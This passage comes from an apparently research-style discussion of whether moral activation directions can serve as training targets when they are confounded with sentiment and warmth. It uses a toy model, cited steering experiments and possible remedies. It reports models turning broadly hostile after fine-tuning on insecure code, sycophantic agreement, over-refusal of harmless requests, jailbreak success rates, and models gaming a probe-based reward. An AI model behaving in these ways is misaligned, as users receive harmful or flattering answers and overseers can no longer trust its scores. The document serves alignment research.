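A more optimistic view is that the confound is tolerable because a push towards a broad notion of goodness would improve conduct as well as tone. The main support for this view comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that narrow training can have unintended effects.

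In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues computed the difference between a fine-tuned model's mean activations on bad answers and on good ones. When they ablated this direction in models fine-tuned on other kinds of harmful data, those models gave far fewer bad answers. The argument is that if many kinds of bad behaviour depend on a common direction, pushing a model the opposite way could improve many kinds of behaviour at once.

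Findings about bad traits may not carry over to good ones. Removing a fault that training has just introduced restores the model to its earlier state, whereas a training target is meant to make the model better than it was. The warmth experiments are also a counterexample to the idea that good traits rise together. Warmth is usually a good trait, but accuracy fell as it rose.

Suppose that, in the toy model, each unit of added warmth also raises or lowers moral value. This side effect then influences how training raises the score, because moral value also counts towards the score.

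| Effect of one unit of warmth on moral value | Change in moral value per point of score |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.54 |
| None | +0.18 |
| −0.2 | −0.05 |

A direction that mixes morality with warmth works fairly well as a training target if warmth improves conduct. But if warmth makes conduct even slightly worse, the score can rise while conduct declines. So whether the confound is tolerable depends as much on whether warmth helps or harms conduct as on how much sentiment the direction contains.

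#### Steering with moral vectors

Experiments that steer models with moral directions support the optimistic view more directly. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) computed one direction in Llama 3.1 for each of five categories of Moral Foundations Theory. They used pairs of sentences that began the same way, with one ending virtuous and the other vicious. For example, a narrator at an animal shelter either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals out of apathy. Each direction was the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token.

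When these directions were used to steer the model's story continuations, GPT-5 judged more than 85% of them virtuous after a strong positive push and less than 20% after an equally strong negative push. In one case, the original model's story left an injured bird on the ground, while in the steered model's version a girl gently picked it up to help.

For safety tests, Hu and colleagues developed a method that adjusts the push to the prompt. A probe first estimates the probability P that the prompt involves the vice in each category. The method ignores probabilities up to 0.2 and sets the strength of each push in proportion to the rest:

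strength = λ × max(0, P − 0.2)

If the probe gives 0.5 for cruelty, 0.3 for unfairness and less than 0.2 for everything else, the method steers the model by 0.3λ towards care and 0.1λ towards fairness. With this steering, attacks designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 19.66% of the time, and the model refused 2.00% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Both rates were lower than without steering.

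This combination is hard to explain by warmth alone. A push that only made the model friendlier and more compliant might reduce wrongful refusals, but it should also make attacks easier. Part of the improvement comes from the probe, which controls when the push is applied, but constant pushes without the probe also improved both rates, although by less. Hu and colleagues attribute the limited success of constant pushes partly to conflicts between moral concerns. For example, a son who kills the man who robbed his mother shows both loyalty and cruelty, so a constant push towards loyalty could lead the model to excuse the killing.

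The directions may well contain sentiment. Hu and colleagues took the key words from dictionaries of virtue and vice and required each pair of endings to match in length and grammar, but not in pleasantness. "Compassion" is a more pleasant word than "apathy", and the judge may also have rated gentle wording as more virtuous. Because the researchers steered the model rather than training it, their results don't cover training, when a quality that is easy to produce can replace the intended one. A stronger moral signal could also have other side effects, since Cho and colleagues found that moral value already distorts judgements of price and grammar.

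### Repairing the target

Researchers who think the confound is repairable can draw on several remedies, most of which the toy model can test.

Balancing the examples is the obvious first step, and it removes a confound in the data. Under representational overlap, however, the toy model's score is still m + 0.3s. If tone is ten times easier to change than conduct, tone then accounts for 0.9/(1 + 0.9), or 47%, of the gain. So a sentiment weight that looks harmless when the direction is only used for measurement can produce almost half of the improvement in training.

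A developer could also combine several directions from different sets of examples, hoping that their errors differ. Suppose one direction has a weight of 0.62 on sentiment and another has the same weight on formality, which is equally easy to change. Averaging the two halves each weight to 0.31. The share of the gain that comes from style falls only from 86% to 76%, because the model can now raise the score in two easy ways. Averaging ten directions with ten different confounds would reduce that share to 39%. If all the directions contain sentiment, averaging them does not help.

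**Penalties on tone** reduce the share of the gain that comes from changing tone. A penalty of 9b² makes tone as hard to change as conduct and lowers that share to 39%. Lowering it to 5% takes a penalty of 119b², which would suppress nearly all changes in tone, including desirable ones such as answering a grieving user more gently than someone asking about tax. The penalty also needs a measure of tone, and if that measure captures some moral content, the penalty will discourage moral improvement as well.

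Penalising agreement instead of tone can also penalise a model for agreeing with a user who has given it a good reason to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that measures against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its answer for good reasons.

**Limited optimisation** means stopping early or keeping the trained model close to the original. In the toy model, this reduces the total change in tone, but tone still accounts for 86% of the gain in score, whether the score rises by half a point or by two. Stopping early is still worthwhile if only large increases in warmth are harmful. The warmth experiments give some reason to doubt that, because Ibrahim and colleagues measured losses in accuracy after only two passes through the training data.

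Another approach is to change the training data to teach the model that it can be warm without agreeing. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried something similar after finding that warmth training made models easier to talk into harmful answers. They rewrote users' messages to sound disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, so that the training data showed warmth during conflict and not only during agreement. They report that this made the models safer than ordinary warmth training did.

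Shi and colleagues had mixed results when they matched tone to task. Llama's rate of non-sycophantic answers more than doubled, from 3.7% to 9.6%, but it still agreed with the user most of the time. Its coding score fell by 11 points. Teaching a model when to be warm also requires someone to decide which tone suits which request, and Shi and colleagues chose a tone for whole datasets rather than for individual messages.

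Finally, developers can check the trained model with fresh probes, extracted after training and never used as a reward. If the old morality score has risen and the new one hasn't, the model has probably learned to score well on the old probe. But a fresh probe extracted from the same pleasantly worded examples would contain the same sentiment, so both scores would rise together. To catch a shift in tone, developers need examples in which tone and conduct conflict. They could compare a cheerful reply that helps a user deceive an elderly relative with a curt one that refuses, and check whether training has raised the cheerful reply's score.
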